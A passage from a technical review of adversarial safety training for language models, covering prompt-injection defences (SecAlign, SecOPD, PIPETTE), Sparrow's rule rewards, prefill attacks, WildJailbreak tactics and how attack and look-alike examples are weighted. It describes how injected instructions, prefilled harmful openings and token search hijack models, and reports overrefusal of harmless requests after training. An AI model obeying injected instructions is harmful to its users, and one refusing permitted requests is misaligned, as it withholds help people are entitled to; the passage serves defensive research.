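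Some replies also don't work as either the better or the worse answer in a pair. Suppose the model explains the risks of owning a single share well, then recommends buying it anyway. Using this reply as the better answer would teach the model to give financial advice, while using it as the worse answer would teach the model to avoid a good explanation. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecOPD* that mixed answers are common under prompt injection, where a model often completes both the user's task and the attacker's.

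#### Reinforcement learning scenario

Here the developer stores only $a$ and a way to score replies. The model writes a new reply each time it meets the scenario, so it gets feedback on the mistakes it currently makes rather than on an old one. For prompt injection, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, use the reward

$$R = U\,(1 - I),$$

where $U$ is 1 if the model completes the user's task and 0 if it doesn't, and $I$ is 1 if it carries out the injected task. On the savings page, the model earns 1 only by summarising the page without recommending the fund. The factor $U$ stops it from earning the reward by refusing to summarise anything.

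The share dialogue needs a different $U$, because the user in it asks for a reply that breaks the rule. The developer could set $U$ to 1 if the reply gives the general information that the rule allows, but someone would then have to judge whether it does as well.

The reward is also crude. A model that ignores the hidden instruction but stops halfway through the summary gets 0, the same as a model that recommends the fund. These failures need different corrections, but the score doesn't distinguish between them. If all attempts in a group get 0, the model learns nothing from comparing them, as with the attackers trained by reinforcement learning.

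In the PIPETTE experiments, He and colleagues compared this reward with supervised training on two small open models. The supervised training taught each model to take the actions it had taken when the injection was absent. Both kinds of training also included ordinary tasks. The researchers ran each comparison with two sets of generated attacks, then tested the models on 40 attacked tasks from a different benchmark, using three attack methods absent from training. The table gives the highest success rate of the three methods, counted by task, and the share of ordinary tasks completed. Ranges cover the two sets of training attacks, and all figures are percentages.

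| Model | Training | Attack success | Ordinary tasks: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised | 12.5–15.0 | 61.9 | 49.5–53.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 27.5–47.5 | 61.9 | 54.6–60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 15.0–20.0 | 40.2 | 15.5–16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement learning | 25.0–27.5 | 40.2 | 25.8–29.9 |

Supervised training made the models harder to attack but did more damage to their performance on ordinary tasks. The two effects may be connected, because an agent that completes only 16% of its ordinary tasks will probably fail at many injected tasks too, whether or not it has learned to ignore injections.

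### Sparrow

Sparrow is a retrained version of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Glaese and colleagues wrote 23 rules for it. To test whether assigning each participant a single rule to attack helped, they collected 538 conversations in which people tried to make the model break a specific rule and 540 in which people tried to make it say anything harmful. People were more likely to get the model to break a rule when that rule was their assigned target. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which people otherwise seldom thought to attack, even though it was on their list of examples.

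Raters also agreed with each other more when judging the specific rules (0.53) than when judging general harmfulness (0.37), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The general instruction was still useful, because at least 19 conversations collected with it contained harms that none of the specific rules covered.

#### The rule reward model

A single rule reward model, which is a copy of Chinchilla, predicts violations of all the rules. It takes a conversation and the text of one rule as input and estimates the probability that Sparrow followed that rule. The researchers compared this design with a classifier that only predicts whether a conversation breaks any rule. Given one conversation with a violation and one without, the rule reward model ranked them correctly 85% of the time and the general classifier 77%. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%.

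A second kind of reward model predicted which reply people would prefer. For each of Sparrow's replies, reinforcement learning used the reward

$$R = \tilde R_{\text{pref}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde R_i - (\text{penalties for length and bad formatting}),$$

where $\tilde R_{\text{pref}}$ is the preference score, $\tilde R_i$ is the score for following rule $i$, and the tildes mean that the scores have been rescaled to comparable ranges. A reply recommending the shares could do well on preference, since it gives the user what they asked for, and badly on the financial rule. As the rule scores are averaged, that one rule makes up only $1/n$ of the rule term.

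#### Where the conversations came from

Sparrow practised on conversations from four sources:

- a dataset of ordinary questions
- conversations with people, some of them adversarial, cut off at a random point so that Sparrow had to continue
- adversarial questions from a language model that the researchers prompted to ask about subjects such as medicine and law
- Sparrow's own earlier exchanges, in which it played both the user and the assistant for up to 12 messages.

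The share dialogue would belong to the second group. If the cut came just before the bad reply, Sparrow would write a new reply and the reward models would score it.

The researchers also trained versions without the adversarial conversations, the rule scores, or both. Training on preferences alone made people like the replies more but also increased rule violations. Adding either adversarial conversations or rule scores reduced violations. The version with both had the fewest, so the attacks reduced violations beyond what the rule scores achieved alone. People still clearly preferred this version's replies to those of the original model.

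#### The 8% violation rate

Sparrow's violation rate of 8% under probing reflects both its training and a selection step, in which the model drafted eight candidate replies each time and used the reward models to choose one. The test covered new conversations on 18 of the rules, but the attackers were the same kind of people as those who had supplied the training data, and they had the same instructions.

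Violation rates did not improve for the five rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest they collected too little data on these rules, partly to protect raters from upsetting material. This explanation fits the first three rules, which had 515 to 562 ratings each, compared with 4,302 for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions.

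This explanation fits medical and legal advice less well. Medical advice had 1,168 ratings and legal advice had 1,022, slightly more than financial advice, which isn't among the five. About 220 of the medical ratings were violations, but only about 80 of the legal ratings (8%) were, so legal advice may still have had too few bad examples.

Another explanation in the Sparrow paper seems more likely for medical advice. Sparrow could search the web, and it often found pages that supported a reply the rule forbade. The people who chose between replies may also have favoured such replies, because many of them had never worked on the rules.

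The violation rate doesn't measure bias, which increased after training. On ambiguous questions designed to expose social stereotypes, the model's bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, where zero means an even balance. The researchers think this happened largely because the trained model was less willing to say that it didn't know.

### Examples that begin with a bad answer

A model can learn to refuse and still be quite capable of continuing a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues compared versions of two open models, Llama-2 and Gemma, with and without safety training. Each model's two versions differed greatly in the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much less after that.

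The researchers then made the version of Llama-2 without safety training begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Those opening words reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%, enough to make it look safe.

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $r$ is a product:

$$p_\theta(h \mid r) = p_\theta(h_1 \mid r)\; p_\theta(h_{>1} \mid r, h_1),$$

where $h_1$ is the first token of the answer and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing only the first factor. If an attacker then gets the model past that first token, it may continue as if it had never had safety training.

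Both supervised training and reinforcement learning encourage this. In supervised training, the people who write example answers don't normally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful opening, so it is never trained to recover from one.

Qi and colleagues therefore made examples that contain a harmful request, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal $s$. The model trains on the refusal only:

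$$L_{\text{recovery}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(r,h,s),\,k}\big[\log p_\theta(s \mid r, h_{\le k})\big].$$

In half of the draws, $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example. In the other half, $k$ is a random number from 1 to 100, and the share dialogue would become a text that starts recommending the shares and breaks off mid-sentence to decline. This reads oddly, but it covers a situation missing from normal data.

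They made 256 such examples and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on them along with ordinary instructions, using its own earlier answers to those instructions as targets. Attack success, in per cent of harmful requests, changed as follows:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes the first 5 tokens of the answer | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Attacker writes the first 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Token search | 36.5 | 18.4 |
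| Attacker varies the settings for random sampling | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The large improvement on the first two attacks is unsurprising because they closely resemble the training examples. The other two use strategies that did not appear in training. Token search succeeded about half as often as before, even though it usually works by making the model more likely to open with agreement. The model remained about as useful, though its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The experiment covered only one small model. Anyone who can retrain that model on harmful examples could still remove its safeguards.

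### Preference pairs against prompt injection

SecAlign turns an ordinary instruction dataset into preference pairs without human labelling. A program takes one example, such as a request to summarise a text, and inserts the instruction from another example into the text. In each pair, the preferred answer is the dataset's answer to the first instruction, and the rejected answer is its answer to the inserted one. In 90% of cases the program adds the instruction at the end of the text. In the rest it first adds a fake answer, so that the original task looks finished.

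Chen and colleagues tested SecAlign on 208 tasks with attacks that were much more elaborate than those in training, including some found by searching for tokens that worked against the trained model. The strongest attack succeeded on 89% of tasks for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 97% for Llama3-8B-Instruct before training. Supervised training reduced these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign reduced them to 1% and 8%. Neither model became less useful by the researchers' measure.

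The test was rather narrow, however. The injected instruction told the model to print a fixed phrase, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer began with a particular word from that phrase. A model that did the user's task first and then obeyed the injection would have passed. The main test also placed the injection at the end of the text, the same position as in training.

#### The position shortcut

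The position of the injected instruction in the training examples affects what the model learns. Meta-SecAlign reports that Llama-3.3-70B completed only 6.2% of AgentDojo's tasks after SecAlign training, down from 59.8%, because it had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In agent tasks, the last instruction is often the user's own request. When a user asked a model trained this way to read a file from a landlord and adjust a rent payment, it returned an empty answer.

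Chen and colleagues fixed this by putting half of the directly inserted instructions at the beginning of the text. Together with answers written by the model itself, this produced the 84.5% in the earlier table, and the change of position alone accounts for 69 percentage points of that. SecAlign had a lower attack success rate on AgentDojo, 0% against 1.9% for the new version, but its agent did almost nothing, which could also explain why it was hard to hijack.

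The trained model could still work with text that merely looks like an instruction. When the researchers asked it to rephrase commands without carrying them out, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% before training. A model that had learned to ignore all commands in a text would fail this test, so it is useful for detecting overtrained defences.

Meta-SecAlign was much weaker against token search. On one set of tasks, the attack succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 53.8% against SecAlign and 98.1% against the untrained model. SecAlign's earlier single-digit attack success rates therefore did not carry over to this larger model.

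#### Scoring every token

Peng and colleagues argue that preference pairs and whole-answer rewards both give too little information, because they judge an answer as a single unit. Their method, SecOPD, scores each token separately. The target model reads the page with the injection and writes an answer $z$. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the same page *without* the injection and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The score for token $t$ is

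$$A_t = \log p_0(z_t \mid x_{\text{clean}}, z_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(z_t \mid x_{\text{attacked}}, z_{<t}).$$

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely, and it needs no judge. If a word in the savings summary has probability 0.6 without the injection and 0.3 with it, its score is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The first word of the fund recommendation might have probability 0.001 without the injection and 0.5 with it, for a score of $\log 0.002 \approx -6.2$. Training on a mixed answer can therefore teach the model to keep the summary and drop the recommendation.

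The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on the same 19,000 examples in three ways. They then trained a new attacker model against each version and gave it ten attempts per task. The attacker succeeded at least once on 97.9% of tasks with the untrained model, 94.0% with Meta-SecAlign, 61.2% with a reward for the whole answer, and 9.0% with SecOPD. The whole-answer reward only measured whether the model followed the injection, so this comparison doesn't show how well a reward that also checks the user's task would have worked.

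The advantage was small on AgentDojo with a fixed attack, which succeeded 4.7% of the time against SecOPD and 5.5% against Meta-SecAlign. He and colleagues later attacked the released SecOPD model on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using two programs that revise their attacks. The programs succeeded on 15% and 30% of tasks, compared with 40% and 70% for the untrained model. SecOPD also completed fewer ordinary AgentDojo tasks, 84.5% compared with 93.8%. SecOPD is an improvement, but the 9% figure doesn't hold for other tasks and attackers.

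### Reasoning from the text of the rules

The training examples described so far show the model what to do, but not which rule applies or why. Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues introduced at OpenAI, adds that reasoning to the training data.

As *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* explains, a reasoning model gives safer answers when its prompt includes the relevant policies, but including all of them makes the prompt very long. The aim is for the model to learn to identify the relevant policy and reason about it without having the text in front of it. With $c$ for the written reasoning, the supervised part of the training minimises

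$$-\log p_\theta(c, s \mid a) = -\log p_\theta(c \mid a) - \log p_\theta(s \mid a, c).$$

In the share dialogue, the reasoning might be that the user is still asking, through the story, which shares to buy, that the rule forbids financial advice but allows general questions, and that the reply should therefore explain the risk without recommending a purchase. Ideally, the same reasoning will work when another user disguises the request differently. But a model can learn to write plausible reasoning and still reach the wrong conclusion, so the final answer needs its own check.

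In the original method, the reasoning model learns from its own reasoning. Later researchers have trained weaker models on the reasoning of stronger ones. This takes fewer resources than developing the ability to reason from scratch, but it brings back the problem of training a model on text written in another model's style. The 2026 paper attributes unsafe behaviour that remains after such training to the base model, which is the weaker model before it learned to reason.

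PIPETTE adapts the idea to prompt injection. Before each action, the agent checks whether the latest material it read contains an instruction, and whether its planned action serves the user's request. The agent first learns the format of these checks from examples that the untrained model wrote when prompted to make them. During reinforcement learning, a judge rewards the agent for making the checks, in addition to the reward for completing the user's task and ignoring the injection.

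On Qwen3-4B, training with the task reward alone reduced the success rate of an unseen attack, which imitates chat messages, from 46.2% to 3.6% of tasks. It also slightly reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed, from 61.9% to 59.8%. The full method, which adds the two checks and a score for individual tokens, reduced attack success to 1.4% and raised ordinary task completion to 64.9%. Most of the protection against this attack came from the task reward, while the additions mainly improved performance on ordinary tasks.

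## How the added examples are weighted

After turning attacks into training examples, the developer decides how much they count against the rest of the training data. With too little weight, the attacks hardly change the model. With too much, the model starts refusing harmless requests. The loss is a weighted average over three kinds of example:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{W}\Big(\sum_{i \in D_{\text{ord}}} w_i\,\ell_i \;+ \sum_{i \in D_{\text{att}}} w_i\,\ell_i \;+ \sum_{i \in D_{\text{ben}}} w_i\,\ell_i\Big), \qquad W = \sum_i w_i.$$

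Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on example $i$, and $w_i$ is that example's weight. $D_{\text{ord}}$ pairs ordinary requests with good answers, $D_{\text{att}}$ pairs attacks with the correct behaviour, and $D_{\text{ben}}$ pairs benign look-alikes (harmless requests that resemble attacks in form) with helpful answers.

### A worked example

Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 training examples are attacks. If every example has the same weight, the attacks carry 2% of the total. If each attack counts tenfold, they carry

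$$\frac{10 \times 2{,}000}{98{,}000 + 10 \times 2{,}000} = \frac{20{,}000}{118{,}000} \approx 17\%.$$

These shares are based on the number of examples, but the loss on an answer is a sum over its tokens. If the attacks end in refusals of 30 tokens and the other answers average 300, the attacks supply 60,000 of about 29.5 million tokens, or 0.2%. The tenfold weight then only raises their share to 2%, the same as their unweighted share of the examples.

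The weight also has to be divided among the attacks. Suppose 1,800 of them reword a single trick, and the other 200 form 20 groups of ten, each with its own trick. If every example has equal weight, the common trick gets 90% of the adversarial weight. If every group has equal weight, it gets about 5%. Each rare attack then counts 180 times as much as each common one, so a single mislabelled example in a small group can do a lot of damage. A compromise is to weight each group by the square root of its size, which gives the common trick about 40%.

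Developers can set the weights in several ways. Researchers have compared some of them under controlled conditions, while others are mostly habit.

| Method | What the developer changes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing ratio | How many examples of each kind the data contains | Controlled tests, mostly of all against none |
| Repeated sampling | How often training draws each example | Mostly habit |
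| Explicit loss weights | The factor $w_i$ itself | Controlled tests of weights that follow the loss; constant factors are mostly habit |
| Selection by difficulty | Which attacks get a weight of zero | A controlled test on two related models |
| Balance across rules and strategies | The total weight of each group | Mostly habit, with some tests of spreading across topics |
| Reward scale | How much each part of the score counts in reinforcement learning | Mostly habit, with a controlled test of weights on whole tasks |

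### Overrefusal and benign look-alikes

Overrefusal means refusing requests that break no rule. Training on attacks makes it more likely, because the model can learn to refuse whatever looks like an attack. Ordinary examples seldom correct this, because few of them look like attacks.

Harmless requests that look dangerous do correct it, and language models can write them. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses three models in a loop. A writer rewrites a harmless request to look more dangerous, a safety classifier decides whether to flag it, and a judge checks whether a flagged request is still harmless. The writer makes the request look more dangerous if the classifier doesn't flag it, and tones it down if the judge considers it harmful.

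One starting point was a request for help with a strongly worded message to a public figure. The first rewrite was a question about how to track an official's private and professional schedule, and the judge rejected it as stalking. The next was about how to follow the official's public appearances to voice disapproval at each one. The classifier flagged this version and the judge accepted it, so it went into the training data with a helpful answer. A professional reviewer checked 200 of the finished requests and approved 91% as harmless but likely to provoke a refusal.

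### WildJailbreak

An earlier dataset, WildJailbreak, contains many more look-alikes. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) began with two public collections of conversations between real users and chatbots. They took the conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged and kept about 16,850 prompts that drew harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics. They then used GPT-4 to search all the prompts for these tactics and new ones. It found 105,438 instances, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 distinct tactics, such as hiding a harmful request in humour.

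Their attack generator, WildTeaming, gives a language model a harmful request and a random selection of these tactics, and the model rewrites the request accordingly. Two classifiers discard rewrites that have drifted off topic or lost their harmful content. The same process, applied to harmless requests, produces look-alikes. WildJailbreak contains about 262,000 examples of four kinds:

- 50,050 plain harmful requests, with refusals
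- 50,050 plain look-alikes, which use alarming words or touch on sensitive subjects, with helpful answers
- 82,728 attacks, made from the harmful requests, with refusals
- 78,706 adversarial look-alikes, made from the harmless requests, with helpful answers.

To find out what each kind contributes, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 300,000 ordinary examples plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The full version added 50,000 examples of each kind, so safety data made up 40% of the total. All table figures are percentages. The "other jailbreaks" are human-written prompts from a separate collection.

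| Added to the ordinary data | Plain harmful requests answered | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, other jailbreaks | Adversarial look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| All four kinds | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |
| Both harmful kinds | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 54.4 |
| Both plain kinds | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| Plain harmful requests only | 5.0 | 58.2 | 49.3 | 2.0 |
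| Both adversarial kinds | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| Attacks only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 44.3 | 54.8 |

Models trained on attacks without look-alikes refused more than half of the adversarial look-alikes, even though the same training run included 300,000 ordinary examples. Training on plain harmful requests did little to protect the model against attacks, and training on attacks alone left it answering almost a third of plain harmful requests.

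The look-alikes also made the model more resistant to the other jailbreaks, which succeeded 36.7% of the time after training on both harmful kinds and 14.0% after training on all four. Without look-alikes, the model may have learned to refuse prompts in WildTeaming's style, which doesn't help against jailbreaks in a different style. With look-alikes in the data, the style no longer predicts the right answer, so the model has to rely on the request itself. The wording of these jailbreaks was new to the model, but their tactics may not have been, since WildTeaming's tactics also came from real users.

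Training on the full mixture largely preserved the model's general usefulness. Compared with training on ordinary data alone, it lowered the win rate on everyday instructions from 75.9% to 74.6% and raised the score for longer conversations from 5.84 to 6.29 out of 10.

### The mixing ratio

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a finding by Bianchi and colleagues that about 5% refusal examples is often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of toxic requests. Li and colleagues cite the same research for a warning that using more than about 2,000 safety examples makes overrefusal worse. Jiang and colleagues found that 2,000 examples helped a lot, but to get satisfactory responses more than 95% of the time across harmful and harmless requests, they needed up to 60,000 safety examples alongside 150,000 ordinary ones, or 29% of the data.

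Differences in the data help reconcile these results. Bianchi's examples included no look-alikes and few elaborate attacks. Half of the WildJailbreak examples were look-alikes, so Jiang and colleagues could add far more data without increasing overrefusal much.

Adding more safety data can make a model less safe. In experiments reported in *DataRx* (2026), three open models were trained on maths problems mixed with varying shares of safety examples. With one safety dataset, a few examples greatly reduced attack success, but adding more sometimes raised it again. With another, the models became less safe as the share of safety examples increased. *DataRx* suggests that the first dataset covered too few kinds of risk, so the models overfitted to them, and that the second contained too many poor examples.

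Li and colleagues varied the ratio of harmful requests, many of them jailbreaks, to harmless look-alikes while keeping the total at 2,400 examples. They started from a Llama model that could follow instructions but had no safety training. After training on harmful requests alone, it gave unsafe answers 2.1% of the time and refused 56.5% of harmless requests. After training on look-alikes alone, the figures were 27.4% and 18.1%. An even mix gave 4.4% and 27.7%. Because the total stayed the same, the differences come from the mixture, not the amount of training.

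They also trained the same model on all of WildJailbreak, which has over a hundred times as many examples. It gave unsafe answers 10.8% of the time and refused 28.5% of harmless requests, so the model trained on the smaller set did better on both averages. However, which model refused fewer harmless requests depended on the test. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests with alarming wording, the WildJailbreak model refused 6.4% and the other model 34.8%. On FalseReject, a harder set, the WildJailbreak model refused 48.7% and the other model 10.5%. The same reversal occurred with a Qwen model.

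Jiang and colleagues based their plain look-alikes on XSTest's categories, while Li and colleagues modelled their loop on the one behind FalseReject. Each dataset worked best on the kind of look-alike it imitated. A low overrefusal rate on one test is therefore weak evidence that a model will accept other harmless requests, just as resistance to one attack is weak evidence that it will resist others.

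Refusal rates can also miss poor answers. When asked how to destroy a city in a strategy board game, the model trained on Li's mixture gave some advice about the game, then warned about destroying real cities and declined to explain how to do that. The judge counted this as a normal answer.

### Self-Mined Hardness

An attack that the model already resists has a loss near zero and teaches it almost nothing, whatever its weight. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, therefore selected attacks by how often they work on the target model itself. They took 5,000 attacks from WildJailbreak and sampled 64 answers to each. Three judge models voted on every answer, and the share that the majority called harmful is the attack's harmful rate:

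$$h(a) = \frac{\text{number of harmful answers to } a}{64}.$$

An attack that produces 16 harmful answers out of 64 has a harmful rate of 25%. Gupta and colleagues kept only attacks with a rate above 0% and below 100%, because there is nothing to correct when an attack never works and no safe answer to use as a target when it always does. For each remaining attack, they picked one of the model's own safe answers at random as the target.

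On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 2,607 attacks never worked, five always did, and 2,388 were usable. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 2,488 were usable. Most usable attacks worked only occasionally. In the easier half of the larger model's pool, 76% produced at most three harmful answers out of 64.

The look-alikes came from WildJailbreak too. The researchers sampled four answers to each, discarded those that the model refused every time, and used one of the helpful answers as the target. They then compared five training sets:

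- the hardest half of the usable attacks
- a random half of the same attacks
- the hardest half, alternating one for one with look-alikes
- the random half, alternating with the same look-alikes
- ordinary harmless requests only, as a control for the effects of further training.

Each attack had the same target answer in every set, so the hardest and random halves differ only in which attacks they contain. The table gives results on test prompts from WildJailbreak, with one attempt per attack, and on ordinary harmless requests from another dataset. All figures are percentages.

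| Training set | Attack success: 8B | 3B | Look-alikes refused: 8B | 3B | Ordinary requests refused: 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 20.1 | 22.4 | 14.3 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary requests only | 12.8 | 11.8 | 32.4 | 17.6 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 1.1 | 83.8 | 90.0 | 32.0 | 55.1 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 0.9 | 78.6 | 91.4 | 35.7 | 43.5 |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1 | 3.4 | 49.0 | 66.2 | 14.3 | 19.0 |
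| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9 | 6.8 | 30.0 | 52.4 | 16.7 | 13.7 |

Training on attacks alone nearly eliminated successful attacks, but both models then refused around four-fifths or more of the look-alikes and about a third to a half of ordinary requests. The control, which was further training on ordinary requests alone, didn't cause these refusals. It did reduce attack success against the smaller model from 20.1% to 11.8%, so further training by itself accounts for part of that model's improvement.

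Adding look-alikes undid much of the damage but also removed some of the protection. Both models still refused look-alikes more often than before training. Gupta and colleagues compared a 1:1 mix of attacks and look-alikes with attacks alone, so their results don't show whether 1:1 is the best ratio. They also didn't try mixing in ordinary requests instead, though the WildJailbreak experiments suggest that this would help less.

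Selecting the hardest attacks made a clear difference only when look-alikes were also present. On the 8B model, it reduced attack success by 2.8 percentage points compared with the random half, but increased refusals of look-alikes by 19 points. If attacks and look-alikes were equally common in use, that would be about seven extra refusals for each violation prevented, or about four for the 3B model. Look-alikes are probably more common than attacks for most products, which would make the tradeoff worse. The hardest half could still be worth using for a rule against helping with weapons.

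The comparison probably understates the effect of difficulty, because a random half contains about half of the hardest attacks. However, the researchers list only one random seed, and both models are from the same family.

The gains also depended on which attacks were used for testing. Attacks from a second dataset, WildGuardMix, succeeded against the 8B model 3.2% of the time before training. When the training data included look-alikes, that rate was 2.9% after training on the hardest half and 4.4% after training on the random half. The 8B model therefore gained little or no protection against these attacks, and it refused more look-alikes. The 3B model did improve, with the rate falling from 6.5% to 1.8% with the hardest half and to 3.8% with the random half.

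### Sampling from a growing pool

When a developer attacks the model repeatedly during training, old attacks accumulate and the training program has to choose among them. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) capped the number of attacks used in each round. They generated 200 new attacks on the current model each round and added them to a pool. The model then trained on 1,000 examples, of which at most 800 were attacks and the rest were clean. The first round therefore used 200 attacks and 800 clean examples, and each round from the fourth onwards used 800 attacks and 200 clean examples.

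From the fifth round, the pool held more than 800 attacks. Howe and colleagues ranked them by loss and by recency, averaged the two ranks to get $r_i$, and sampled with weights

$$w_i \propto e^{0.005\, r_i},$$

where a higher rank means a higher loss or a more recent attack. An attack 140 places below another is about half as likely to enter the round, and one 1,000 places below is less than 1% as likely. The rule favours attacks that still work while keeping some older ones in circulation. The researchers varied the model and the attack rather than the sampling rule, so their results don't show whether it beats drawing attacks at random.

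Most of the models were classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The training attacks used a search to choose a string of tokens to add to the end of the text. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and accuracy on clean text usually held steady or improved. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness.

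How well this protection carried over to other attacks depended on the size of the model and on what had changed:

- A different token search, weaker than the one in training: models of every size gained protection.
- The same search with its string placed 90% of the way through the text: larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving.
- The same search with its string at the start: no model gained reliable protection.
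- Training on random strings, then testing with the stronger search: smaller models gained more than larger ones, but attack success still only fell from above 95% to below 75%.

No weighting of the pool could have fixed the failure on strings at the start, because the pool contained none.

Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation the attacker and defender needed. At every model size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore its success rate by less than doubling its own. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so it might eventually disappear if the trend continues.

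### Weights that follow the loss

Explicit weights can apply to parts of an answer as well as to whole examples. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) puts extra weight on the tokens that matter most to a refusal and reports that this improves robustness further.

For whole examples, a developer can let the current losses determine the weights. Suppose an opponent chooses weights $q_i$ that add up to 1, wants the weighted loss to be as high as possible, and pays a penalty for moving away from equal weights:

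$$\max_{q} \Big\{ \sum_i q_i \ell_i - \tau \sum_i q_i \log (n q_i) \Big\}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of attacks and $\tau$ sets the size of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the weights adding up to 1, gives

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}.$$

If three attacks have losses of 1, 1 and 3, the hardest gets 79% of the weight when $\tau = 1$ and 38% when $\tau = 10$. A very large $\tau$ gives almost equal weights. A very small $\tau$ gives nearly all the weight to the hardest attack, which brings training closer to the original worst-case objective of adversarial training, though only among the attacks already collected.

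In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by adding it to existing methods of continuous adversarial training. They kept the data and the attack procedure the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the weighting. They tested the models on 40 harmful requests with four types of attack and on 40 simple harmless requests.

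With one training method, reweighting reduced average attack success on Mistral-7B from 44.1% to 20.6%, while the number of harmless requests the model answered fell only from 39 to 38. On Zephyr-7B, attack success fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the number of harmless requests answered fell from 39 to 19. With another method, reweighting reduced attack success on Llama-3-8B from 6.3% to zero, but the number of harmless requests answered fell from 40 to 26. A different way of setting $\tau$ kept the number answered at 40 but reduced attack success only to 4.5%. Reweighting can therefore make overrefusal much worse on some models but not others.

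The strength of the reweighting mattered a lot. On Mistral, one fixed setting produced an attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than the 44.1% with equal weights. The best result came from recalculating $\tau$ at every training step and limiting how unequal the weights could become. Raising that limit too far made the model easier to attack again, perhaps because a few examples then dominated training.

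A high loss can also indicate a bad example. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the related problem of harmful examples in a customer's fine-tuning data. These tend to have a higher loss than the rest, so the method gives them *less* weight. In one test, the learned weights reduced the score for harmful output from 11.2 to 1.2, while accuracy on the customer's task stayed at about 93%.

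When a developer relies on an error-prone judge, some high-loss attacks expose real weaknesses, while others have the wrong target answer because the judge mislabelled them. Reweighting by loss increases the influence of both, so the highest-loss examples are the most worth checking by hand.

### Balance across rules and strategies

Weights on single examples don't stop a common trick from dominating. If all 1,800 rewordings in the worked example have a moderate loss, together they may still outweigh 200 harder attacks. A worst-group objective addresses this by averaging the loss within each group $g$ and training on the group with the highest average:

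$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{|g|} \sum_{i \in g} \ell_i.$$

The 1,800 rewordings would then get no weight as long as the model did worse on some other trick. Small groups make this average noisy, and someone has to decide which attacks belong together. Recent research has used similar objectives but has not tested this one on groups of attacks. Zhang and colleagues reweight single examples, while *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a worst-case objective for changes in people's preferences.

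*CHASE* (2026) offers good reason to balance the attack strategies in training data. It describes a model trained only on attacks from PAIR, a method in which a language model repeatedly revises its attacks. Training reduced PAIR's success by 87.3%, but the protection collapsed against attacks that work differently. A developer whose data consists mostly of PAIR attacks could expect something similar. However, the model's training data left out other strategies entirely, so this experiment doesn't show how much weight a rare strategy needs.

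Li and colleagues offer more direct evidence, although their groups are closer to topics than to strategies. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, such as one for financial fraud. From a larger dataset, they selected 1,200 harmful prompts that together activated as many safety-related features as possible for their length. Training on this selection instead of a random 1,200 reduced unsafe answers from 24.3% to 17.3% on one jailbreak test and from 19.7% to 10.0% on another.

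When the selection ignored length, it favoured long, elaborate jailbreaks. The resulting model did about as well on the jailbreak tests but worse on simple harmful questions. On one set of these, it gave unsafe answers 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.7% after random selection and 0.6% with the correction for length.

*ARES* (2026) adjusts the balance earlier, while generating the attacks. Its generator first picks a category, such as deception, and then a specific item within it, such as making a deepfake. Both picks are uniformly random at first. When an attack succeeds, its item and category become more likely to be picked again, on the assumption that related attacks will also work. This shifts the training data towards the groups on which the model currently fails, much as a worst-group objective would. But the method can only increase a group's share after an attack from that group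 has succeeded.

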